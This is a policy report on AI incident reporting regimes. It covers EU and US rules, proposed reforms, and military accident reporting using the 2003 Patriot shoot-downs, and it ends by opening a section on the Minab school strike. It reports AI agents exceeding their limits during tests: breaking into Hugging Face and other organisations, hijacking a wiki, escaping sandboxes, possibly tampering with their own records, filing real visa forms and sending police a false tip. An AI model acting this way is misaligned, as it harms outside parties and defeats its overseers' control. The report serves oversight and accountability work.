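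### The Commission's inquiries

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models also attacked outside organisations during tests. In October it asked both companies for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported those inquiries.

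On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Some accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, already describe an investigation, but the Commission had not yet formally opened one.

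People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would give the Commission a case that did not depend on whether the breach was a serious incident. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exclusion, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. The companies might also point out that the July breach happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

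OpenAI has filed another EU incident report, about agents that took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

### Seven proposed changes

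In September 2026, Zaheed Kara proposed seven changes to reporting rules in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy research organisation. Each corresponds to a gap in the Hugging Face case:

1. Make developers report near misses. OpenAI knew on 5 July that its models had taken over an internal service, six days before they broke into Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 8 July. California's 15 days would have lasted until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.
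2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would settle the EU dispute about research, and California could no longer exclude an incident because it happened during a test.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with legal powers could have examined OpenAI's decisions in June and early July, which METR agreed to leave alone.
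4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face might then have contacted OpenAI several days sooner. A simple label would probably not have been enough, however, because the models worked partly through other people's accounts.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve. Most of METR's transcripts were missing some activity, and they did not give times for individual actions. METR also could not rule out that the models had altered some of the records before OpenAI copied them.
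6. Pilot a safe harbour, meaning limited legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI had no such protection when it published its findings.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but its models were back on the internet the next day. An outside check might have caught the problem, although the models also used a flaw that nobody had known about.

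OpenAI had no clear duty to tell California about a breach that the company considered unprecedented. This is stronger evidence against the current rules than GovAI's observation that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. California and the EU do not publish individual reports, so the public would not have learned of these incidents from mandatory reports even if companies had filed them.

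### Cost, over-reporting and legal risk

A near-miss rule could produce far too many reports. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this set of tests, and models often try to cheat, mostly in harmless ways such as looking up answers online. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring a report only when a model gets past a control meant to contain it. That would cover the takeover OpenAI discovered on 5 July but not a failed attempt to reach the internet in early May.

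Reporting also takes staff time when a company most needs it for containment. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short first notice where rapid reporting would interfere with that work, and a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask. OpenAI's handling of another breach supports this idea. After one of its agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government because it wanted to finish its own investigation first. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

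Independent investigations would take more resources. METR's needed three researchers, help from OpenAI staff and a large amount of computing, and it still didn't cover the company's decisions. Governments could probably carry out a few full investigations a year, but not one for every near miss, so they would need a higher threshold for investigating an incident than for reporting it.

Legal risk is harder to deal with. In the week that OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and attorneys general in other states also approached it, according to Axios. California's attorney general announced an investigation too. Other developers could conclude that saying nothing is safer. But OpenAI might well have faced these inquiries anyway, because Hugging Face had already gone public and contacted law enforcement.

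A safe harbour would reduce that risk, but it could also protect a company from claims by people it harmed. NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation limits this problem by offering no immunity for accidents or crimes. A similarly limited safe harbour for AI would protect a developer that reported a takeover of its own internal service, as OpenAI could have done on 5 July, but would not cover claims over the later attack on Hugging Face.

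Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report applies only to what a company finds in its own risk assessments, the company could also avoid reporting by skipping the assessments or making them less thorough. They recommend setting minimum requirements for the assessments as well as for the reports.

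## Anthropic's disclosures and the US federal reporting scheme of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions during tests. One model had filed visa applications on a live government website, and another had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. A White House task force responded the same day by calling such disclosures an obligation, and six days later it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for them. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta.

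### The visa applications and the police tip

The first model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October. The department had processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. If somebody had noticed the May application when it was filed, Anthropic might have prevented the 19 in August.

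The other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted, in which it claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page did not describe a perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

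Both Anthropic and the authorities confirmed that Claude had submitted the false tip, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The tip did little damage because the police flagged it as spam and did not pass it to investigators. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

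### Three intervals

The Philadelphia police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That delay combines two intervals, and a third follows them:

- **Event to detection:** the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic detected it in late September, about ten weeks later.
- **Detection to report:** Anthropic told the police in early October, somewhere between a few days and two and a half weeks after detecting the tip.
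- **Report to correction:** by 9 October Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, at most about a week after telling the police.

Most reporting deadlines limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. If Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and had 72 hours to report it, the deadline would have been 1 October, 75 days after the model sent the tip. A 24-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by two days. Even if Anthropic had called the police immediately, they would have heard about the tip 72 days after it was sent.

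Anthropic was slow to detect other incidents besides the tip. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had compromised outside organisations. Anthropic says that a misconfiguration had given the test machines live internet access, and that neither it nor its evaluation partner knew. The April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which is fairly good evidence that sharing reports can help other companies detect incidents sooner.

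The July search covered cybersecurity tests, which may be why it did not find the visa application from May. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. The office also complained that the company had not answered an earlier question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and whether it had told any government body.

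A rule that addressed slow detection would have to require developers to act before they discover an incident, such as by reviewing the logs of any test with internet access within seven days. Anthropic would then have had to check the police run by 25 July. Reviewing that many runs would be expensive, and the reviewer, whether a person or another model, could still miss a short message in a web form. A cheaper rule would require every report to give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that regulators could see which companies take months to notice their incidents.

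The third interval is also harder to measure than it appears from the dates. Switching off internet access stopped the behaviour, but Anthropic described the measure as temporary, until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that the company had revised its evaluation process, but the feedback loop is complete only once somebody has checked that the revised process works.

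### What the White House demanded

The task force that responded to Anthropic is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred term for AI. In a statement to Axios on 9 October, it said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. According to Aydogan, the force called this a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but did not say how it would enforce it or what the penalties would be.

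The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At that meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

The next day, three agencies published ten recommended practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) describes the practices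 as voluntary. In a press release, the NSA (2026) said the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them.

### What is binding

Apart from the duties of defence contractors, no federal rule clearly requires an AI developer to report an incident like these two. The task force called disclosure an obligation but cited no penalty, and a White House statement cannot normally create a legal duty for private companies unless a law authorises it. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed a joint commitment with the White House at the end of September. It deals mainly with independent audits and internal controls, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation.

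The state laws are binding, but Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the laws' thresholds. Criminal law is also of limited use, because the federal computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a system without authorisation, which is difficult to show when an agent acted without instructions.

A binding federal rule on reporting cyberattacks is close to completion. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. SC Media predicted a final rule by September in *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026)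 reports that it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November.

CIRCIA would not fill the gap, because the duty to report falls on the operator that suffers the attack. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the power company would have to report it. The agent's developer might have no duty to report under the same rule, although it would probably know far more about the cause.

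Michael's process appears unfinished. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says he was still discussing reporting protocols with AI companies at a task force meeting in mid-November. This is weak evidence by itself, because Emergent is a software company and its article gives the wrong date for the meeting. But it fits Fischer and Presta's account from two weeks later, in which companies still chose what to disclose.

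The administration has put more emphasis on encouraging reports than on demanding them. At the November meeting, the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could describe attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The matter was urgent because the law that supports sharing cyber-threat information was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). On 8 December, Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (2026) reported a presidential memo that gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats, partly by easing companies' liability. A false tip to the police is not obviously a cyber threat, so a company in Anthropic's position could not be sure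 the memo would help it.

### Control incidents and near misses

The federal guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to, and so compromise the rules, controls or security measures that define their task or keep humans in charge of them. These limits may be explicit or implicit. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

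The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, because the model's task was limited to a practice form. If an engineer had stopped the model after it began typing into the real form but before it pressed "submit", that would probably have been a control near miss.

The police tip is a harder case. Anthropic had asked the model to make up tasks and perform them, and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so a company could argue that the model had followed its instructions. The word "implicit" weakens that argument, because nobody who asks for example tasks expects a false statement to the police. The company could also argue that a message in a spam folder was not "significant". The guidance leaves a common severity score to future work and advises each organisation to set its own criteria for now, so two developers could classify the same event differently.

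A control incident does not have to harm anyone or affect anyone outside the company, so the definition is much broader than California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident, which mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe. The broader definition would clearly have covered the takeover of an internal service that OpenAI discovered before the Hugging Face attack.

Control incidents also differ from cybersecurity incidents, which federal law defines as events that endanger, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that break laws or security policies. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as the table shows.

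| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment its operator did not authorise | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A model submits real visa applications instead of practice ones | Yes | Arguable |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private files | No | Yes |

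The last example is not a control incident because an attacker directed the agent. This distinction helps people who study why agents misbehave on their own, but a company may not know the cause when it has to decide whether to report. An agent that sends private files to a stranger may have read a hidden instruction or may have acted without one, and finding out could take days of work on the logs. A reporting rule should therefore allow a company to file first and classify the event later. Michael's process may avoid this problem, since Hoefer says the task force is also looking at hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user deliberately gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

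The NSA's press release differs slightly from the joint definition, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. That description might exclude an agent that disabled a log inside its developer's own network, which the joint definition would cover. The difference matters little while the practices are voluntary, but a binding rule would have to specify whether such actions count.

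### Evidence and after-action reports

According to Hoefer, the guidance calls on developers not only to notify the government but also to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. An after-action report describes what happened, how staff responded and what the organisation should change.

For the visa applications, the evidence would include the error on the practice form, each page the model then opened, and what it typed and when. Tamper-resistant logs matter because an agent may alter its own records, as some of OpenAI's models tried to do.

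The failed page would explain why the model looked for another form, but investigators doing a root-cause analysis would also have to ask whether the instructions covered what to do if the form failed, why the test allowed access to the live website, and why nobody stopped the model between May and August. If the after-action report recommended only a more reliable practice form, the next test could fail in the same way.

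Three of the ten practices concern dealings with people outside the company: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance also advises developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. It provides for sharing information on incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The evidence partly supports this criticism, because companies have been slow to disclose incidents when they could choose the timing. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months and told the public only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

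The Gemini case also leaves open whether Google or the laboratory should have made the report. The laboratory ran the test and may have held the logs, while Google knew the model best. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

### A defence agency or a civilian one

Michael's appointment makes a defence or security agency likely to receive the reports, though his assignment is to design the reporting process and the Pentagon may not be the recipient. There is a serious case for choosing such an agency. When an AI agent breaks into a network, the victim may not know whether it was a failed test or a foreign attack. The NSA can compare the intrusion with secret intelligence that a civilian agency may not have. It can also protect technical details that would help attackers,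 and it already has a centre for AI security.

This argument is much weaker for the visa forms and the police tip, which had nothing to do with an enemy. A police department and a consular service most needed to know about them, and the lessons would be useful to any company that tests agents on the web. If a security agency classified the reports, most of those companies could not read them. The Pentagon also buys and uses AI, so it could have an interest in how the government describes its suppliers' failures. Aviation dealt with a similar conflict by sending confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator that disciplines pilots.

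NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA in this field, since it has technical expertise and no power to fine AI developers. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) shows that the administration's earlier AI Action Plan made NIST the lead agency for including AI in incident-response standards. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May with more than 400 participants. However, it mainly writes standards and does not run an emergency service, so it would be a poor place to report an attack in progress.

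CISA has more relevant experience because it already takes reports of cyber incidents and will receive those that CIRCIA requires. In November it expanded its reporting form to include more detail from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. That format would suit the Hugging Face breach better than it would suit a false tip in a web form. CISA's position in the government is also uncertain. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* on 5 October that the agency had no visible role in the task force, but CISA co-wrote the guidance that appeared 11 days later.

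Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. By that standard, the NSA is well placed to help stop an attack, and a civilian body is better placed to collect lessons from many companies. A developer should not have to work out which purpose applies before it reports. The government could require CISA to receive every report, alert the NSA at once to a suspected attack, and send the rest to NIST for analysis. This would add a step when speed matters most, so CISA would need staff on duty at all hours who could recognise an attack.

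## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and military accident reporting

Armed forces already investigate their own accidents, so a duty to report AI failures would add to an existing system. Two events in the 2003 Iraq war show how that system handles a computer's mistake. US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the Patriot system classified the aircraft as enemy missiles, and three aviators died. The Patriot did not learn from data, but its crews, like many users of military AI now, had to decide quickly whether to trust a computer's classification.

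### What American forces must report

The US armed forces call an accident a "mishap". The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), amended in 2019, defines this as an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or property damage. It sorts mishaps into four classes:

- Class A: a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2 million of damage;
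- Class B: a permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or at least $500,000 of damage;
- Class C: an injury or illness that costs someone a day or more of work, or at least $50,000 of damage;
- Class D: a lesser recordable injury, or at least $20,000 of damage.

The department has since raised the dollar amounts. The services must investigate all Class A, B and C mishaps, and Class D mishaps that are work-related.

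Classifying accidents by injury and cost works badly for software failures. Suppose the navigation software in an unarmed $15,000 drone mistakes a river for a road and flies the drone into a hill. The loss is too small to count as Class D, even though the same software may be running in a thousand other drones. Each service sets its own rules for losses this small, and for near misses.

### Two investigations of the same event

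A serious mishap usually leads to two investigations, one for learning and one for accountability. Different people must conduct them.

| | Safety investigation | Legal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another mishap | Establish the facts and preserve evidence |
| Confidentiality for witnesses | Investigators may promise it in some cases, including aviation and friendly fire | The safety privilege does not apply |
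| Use in discipline or lawsuits | Forbidden for privileged information | Allowed |
| What the public can obtain | Facts, but not the investigators' analysis | The report, subject to freedom-of-information rules |

In the American forces, safety privilege covers what witnesses say under a promise of confidentiality, and also the investigators' findings on causes and their recommendations. It does not cover wreckage or raw flight data, which both safety and legal investigations can use. If a missile operator admits to a safety investigator that she never looked at a second screen, her commander cannot use that admission to punish her, though he could if she made it to a legal investigator.

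The privilege also means that the public may learn what happened but not why the safety experts think it happened. A service's safety centre may release a version of the findings without names, dates, places and other identifying details, but the Department of Defense forbids this if publicity has made the event recognisable even without them. The findings may come out after 30 years.

Some outsiders get limited access sooner. The leaders of the two congressional armed services committees can read parts of a report during a briefing but cannot pass them on. Allied safety agencies can receive reports under a reciprocal agreement, and contractors can if they sign a nondisclosure agreement, but neither normally gets the confidential witness statements. Inside the department, the services must send the lessons to every affected organisation and monitor repairs until they are complete.

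### Combat losses and friendly fire

These rules mostly exclude combat. They exempt damage from direct enemy action and from manoeuvring in response to a "perceived hostile threat". Suppose a helicopter's warning software reports a missile that doesn't exist, and the pilot hits a power line trying to dodge it. On a literal reading, nobody has to report the crash as a mishap, although the software's developer would need to know about the false alarm.

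Units must report friendly fire within 48 hours, and both a safety and a legal investigation must follow. The service that suffered the greater loss normally leads the safety investigation, while the commander responsible for the region orders the legal one. Safety investigators can also send other units an urgent warning once that commander has endorsed it.

The instruction directs the 48-hour notices to Joint Forces Command, which was to keep a database of causes. That command closed in August 2011, two months after the instruction appeared, but the 2019 version still lists its telephone number. Other offices have presumably taken over the work.

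On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Frank, 2026, *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*). The Pentagon's definition of the new term covers only US and allied forces, although the words could also describe a mistaken attack on civilians. The old definition likewise left out civilians with no connection to the force. An attack on a bus that a crew mistook for a troop carrier also fits the definition of a mishap poorly, because the crew meant to destroy the vehicle. Armed forces examine civilian deaths from such attacks through separate civilian harm assessments.

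### How British forces report

British military aviation uses a system closer to civil occurrence reporting. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1410*, personnel file a Defence Air Safety Occurrence Report, and the organisation has to identify any corrective action and record when it is complete. If the occurrence involves a civil-registered aircraft, the report should also go into the civil system.

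After an accident, or a serious or sensitive incident, the unit or another responsible body must also send a faster notice. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Significant occurrence notifications (SON) form*, this alerts the ministry, the headquarters that runs overseas operations and the head of the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal safety regulator.

In 2026 the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA26/09* made the inadvertent release of "stores", meaning bombs and other aircraft loads, reportable. If a drone's software dropped a bomb without a command, somebody would now have to report it even if the bomb landed harmlessly in a field. For maintenance staff, the Authority's *Regulatory Article 4814* adds a version of aviation's just culture, telling organisations not to reprimand people for reporting and to tell them what came of their reports.

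Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch examines serious accidents. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which puts it outside the chain of command of the unit involved but still within the Ministry of Defence, whereas the NTSB is independent of the agencies it investigates. After a death or serious injury, the ministry can hold a service inquiry to find out what happened and how to prevent a recurrence. The ministry's *Service Inquiries (SI)* collects the published reports. Britain therefore publishes much of the kind of analysis that the American military withholds as privileged.

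### The Tornado

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado jet was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

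The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot computer identified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them.

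The Patriot operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had little else to check the computer's classification against, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

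The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. Procedures existed for flying with a broken IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken. The battery could also have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

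The crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, reached the same conclusion in its own investigation and found no negligence. The British board went beyond the question of blame and listed contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, both sides' IFF and the planning of the aircraft's route. It found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

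### The F/A-18

On 2 April, ten days later, a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. This time the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. Requiring more people to agree before a launch is therefore a weak safeguard if they all rely on similar displays.

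The most important public analysis of the two cases together is a short summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. It identifies three general weaknesses but does not give the F/A-18 crews' decision time or describe their displays, and it warns that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

The first was IFF. The encrypted version "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The hazard was known before either aircraft took off, much as controllers near Washington knew the helicopter route was hazardous years before the collision there.

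Air defence units also shared far less information than planners assumed. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that connection was poor.

The third weakness was the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the software had correctly identified every enemy missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile. It would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would have been wrong. The real error rate was evidently much lower, but the example shows why a crew should not trust an alarm just because the system is usually right.

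The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. More control could also weaken the defense against a large attack. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, but if Iraq had fired dozens at once, crews who stopped to question each alarm might have let some through. A reasonable compromise would be to let crews adjust the degree of automation to the threat, but someone would have to judge the threat correctly beforehand.

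### Did the first lesson reach the other batteries?

Pilots had heard about the danger. In his last e-mail home, White wrote that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). But pilots could not change a battery's software or rules of engagement.

It is much less clear what the other Patriot crews learned. Neither the British nor the American summary mentions a warning to them between the two shoot-downs. Burnham reported in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that the commander of the air campaign said on 5 April that every measure had been taken to prevent friendly fire. Both aircraft had been lost by then, so whatever measures were in place had not been enough.

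Even a fast warning might not have saved White if its advice was too narrow. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would have helped a second Tornado but not White's aircraft, which the system took for a ballistic missile. A broader instruction to question every classification and delay firing where possible would have had a better chance of saving him.

The 2011 reporting rules would have required notice of the first shoot-down by 25 March, eight days before the second. That would have left enough time to send every battery an urgent message, if the commander approved one before investigators knew the full cause.

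### What changed and what stayed secret

The British board made 12 recommendations, and the head of the RAF's Strike Command added three. They included having every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure set off a cockpit warning. In May 2004 the ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornados of that model.

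Cooperation during the inquiry was good, and the RAF had access to American witness statements. But while Britain could fix problems with its own aircraft, only the US Army could change the Patriot's criteria. The board could therefore only recommend sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

The public waited almost 14 months after the Tornado's loss for the British summary, and 20 months for Central Command's finding on the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Keeping some of it secret was justified, because an enemy who knew Patriot's exact criteria for identifying missiles could design missiles to evade them.

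Secrecy delayed inquiries, and so did the need to wait for other investigations. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists a British inquiry into one tank firing on another in Iraq that took 28 months. It could not begin until the military police had finished their investigation. Another British inquiry, into an American attack on a British vehicle, waited for the American report. It is understandable to put possible crimes first, but other crews keep using the same equipment in the meantime.

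Even a late, partial report can be useful. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, has drawn lessons from the Tornado findings for Australia's new air defence missiles. Informal records are a poor substitute for such reports. For example, *Incident 445*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI harms, wrongly describes the US Army Patriot that killed White as the Navy's.

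Identifying friendly aircraft is still difficult more than 20 years after the Patriot shoot-downs. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, lists a US Navy jet that the Navy shot down over the Red Sea in December 2024, three American jets apparently lost to Kuwaiti air defences in March 2026, and an F-16 that another American aircraft mistakenly targeted that December. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that, in the Red Sea case, Navy investigators found that an officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. These cases cannot show whether the Patriot repairs worked.

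### How far the case applies to systems that learn from data

Investigators found no broken part in the battery that shot down the Tornado. The computer applied its criteria, and the aircraft met them. The hospital's X-ray model can likewise miss collapsed lungs without malfunctioning. But people had written the Patriot's criteria, so investigators could compare them with the Tornado's flight, decide they were too broad and ask for tighter ones.

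A system that learns from data has no equivalent list to correct. For example, a classifier trained on thousands of radar tracks, very few of which show a friendly jet descending without an IFF reply, might give the Tornado a 94% probability of being a missile. Its developer could replay the track, add a simulated reply or flatten the descent, and see how the probability changes. This might show that the model relies heavily on the missing reply, but it would not identify every other aircraft that the model confuses with a missile. Retraining the model on this track could also make it worse at recognising others, so the developer would have to test the new version on far more than that flight.

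The replay also requires the original sensor data and the exact version of the model that was in use. If the developer updates the model every month and deletes the old versions, investigators may find that the current version classifies the Tornado correctly and never learn why the earlier one misclassified it.

The findings about people and organisations apply much better to learned classifiers. A crew can trust a learned classifier too much, or lack the information or time to question it. Such a classifier might make fewer errors than the Patriot's broad criteria did, but most of its alarms could still be false if friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by thousands to one.

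The Patriot cases are least helpful for errors that nobody notices. An air force knows when one of its jets fails to return, and it has strong reason to find out why. But if targeting software mistakes a farmer's truck for an ammunition truck, the unit may record the truck's destruction as a success. The unit has lost no one, and no component has failed. To find such errors, a force would have to review a sample of its strikes, including apparently successful ones, and check what it actually hit.

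## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The evidence points strongly to the United States, whose forces used an AI decision-support system called Maven to prepare targets for the campaign. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and people familiar with it disagree about how much the software contributed.

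### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

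Air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and staff at the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes the provincial governor, who said the missiles hit the school at 10:45. Later accounts put the strike at least half an hour after that. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, quotes a teacher who was standing in the schoolyard at about 11:16 when the first missile hit. She said a second followed in less than a minute. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry reported three attacks.

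Death tolls range from 156 to 175. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* gives 175 as the toll for all of Minab that day, so the figure may include people who died in other buildings. Iranian officials also reported a toll of 168, which the local prosecutor lowered to 156 on 9 April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars has since identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Airwars checked the official names against other sources, so its figure of about 157 is the most reliable. At least 95 people were wounded.

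### What the US government has said

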